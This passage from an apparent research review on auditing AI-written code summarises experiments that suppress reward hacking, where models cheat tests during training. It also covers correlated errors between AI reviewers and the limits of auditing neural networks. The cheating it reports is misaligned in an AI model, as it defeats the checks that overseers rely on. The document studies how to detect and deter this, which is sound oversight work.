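For 16 answers, this is 3.75 if one passes, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if fifteen pass. A cheat therefore has a much stronger effect when it is the only passing answer than when it is one of many. Li and colleagues check the groups with the fewest passes first, until they use up a set budget.

The size of the penalty also matters. In the programming task, a pass earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. If every pass in a group is a cheat and the auditor lowers them all to 0.5, every answer has the same score and the model learns nothing from the group. Lowering them to −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it, trains the model against cheating. With the same number of low-pass groups checked at each step, cheating ended at 46% of answers when the auditor lowered scores to 0.5 and 0.04% when it lowered them to −2.5.

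The main comparison used a 4-billion-parameter model that already cheated in about a quarter of its answers. There were enough strong checks for a third of the passes. The ranges below cover three runs.

| Answers that received the strong check | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single passes chosen at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups chosen at random | 36% to 52% |
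| Whole groups with the fewest passes | Close to zero |

The last method also used about half as many checks as the random methods, because there were fewer passes to check once cheating stopped. On new programming problems, it almost eliminated cheating but made no detectable difference to how many the model solved. In an arithmetic task, it used 28% as many checks as checking every pass and stayed within about two points of that approach's accuracy.

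On the programming task, a budget large enough to check only 10% of the passes left cheating at 40% to 45%, while a budget for 20% was enough to suppress it. Both tasks used small models and only 40 training steps, so the budget a large model would need is unknown.

A literal auditor might one day serve as the strong check, especially where no better test suite exists. Neither paper tried this, and the checks they used gave reliable answers. Li and colleagues warn that a strong check with blind spots would push the model towards them.

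### Would the auditor share the author's mistakes?

If a model writes code under a false assumption, a similar model may make the same assumption when it reviews the code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

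Running the code is the best way to catch errors the models share, because the result doesn't depend on their assumptions. If both models wrongly predict that a function returns "False" for 1900, a single run will expose the error. But someone has to test 1900, and two models with the same blind spot may both omit it. Fuzzing can supply inputs that neither model would choose, but it can't identify which results are wrong.

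### Who supplies the intent?

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a few very small experiments. AI reviewers examined short Python functions, each with one planted bug, and had no specification to check them against. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on how much specialist knowledge the bug required, and reviewers from different companies showed the same pattern. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between known values. In all five runs with one model, the reviewer raised a different concern and declared the function correct.

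A literal report that named the method would have given a specialist the chance to object. The specialist's knowledge would still have been necessary, so separating description from judgement doesn't remove the need for intent and only makes clear who has to supply it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) similarly argues that users must now check whether AI-written tests capture what they wanted, which shifts their work without reducing it.

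The auditor also needs some idea of what the user might want, even if it leaves the verdict to them. A program has more behaviours than any report can list, so the auditor must guess which ones a person would care about. For Lahiri's request to remove duplicates, the useful fact is that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4. Reporting only that 1, 2, 3 stays the same would be accurate but unhelpful.

### Too many accurate findings

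Curl's maintainers have seen how much work a batch of mostly accurate reports can create. Even unrequested information can slow people down. In a randomized trial described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers took longer when they saw AI-written patches because they felt responsible for checking them. Hiding the patches behind a click removed the delay.

One reply is to send people only the cases where they are likely to help. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the model's verdict stood unless its confidence was low, so people rated 280 of 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3% with human raters, and to 91.3% when the raters also saw the model's evidence. Some of the last gain may have come from practice, since the same division of work later reached 90.3% with more experienced, unaided raters.

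This depends on the model being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and it means nobody looks at the cases where the model is confident but mistaken. For code, an auditor could at least attach a runnable example to each finding. More findings would then be quick to confirm, but somebody would still have to decide which ones matter.

### Systems without readable source code

A neural network runs on ordinary code, but that code mostly describes how to multiply and add very large sets of numbers. Those numbers determine how the network behaves, but they contain no written rule for which requests it will refuse. Christiano and colleagues expect a trained model to reason in "a messy and complicated way", with different shortcuts for different situations. An auditor can run the network and record its answers, but can't read the network's rules as it would read the terms of a contract.

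Literal-behaviour auditing can still cover much of what surrounds a network, including its reward code, the tools it can use and the programs it writes. Discovering what the network has worked out internally is a separate problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. There is no equivalent of running a function on 1900 to check that this mapping is right.
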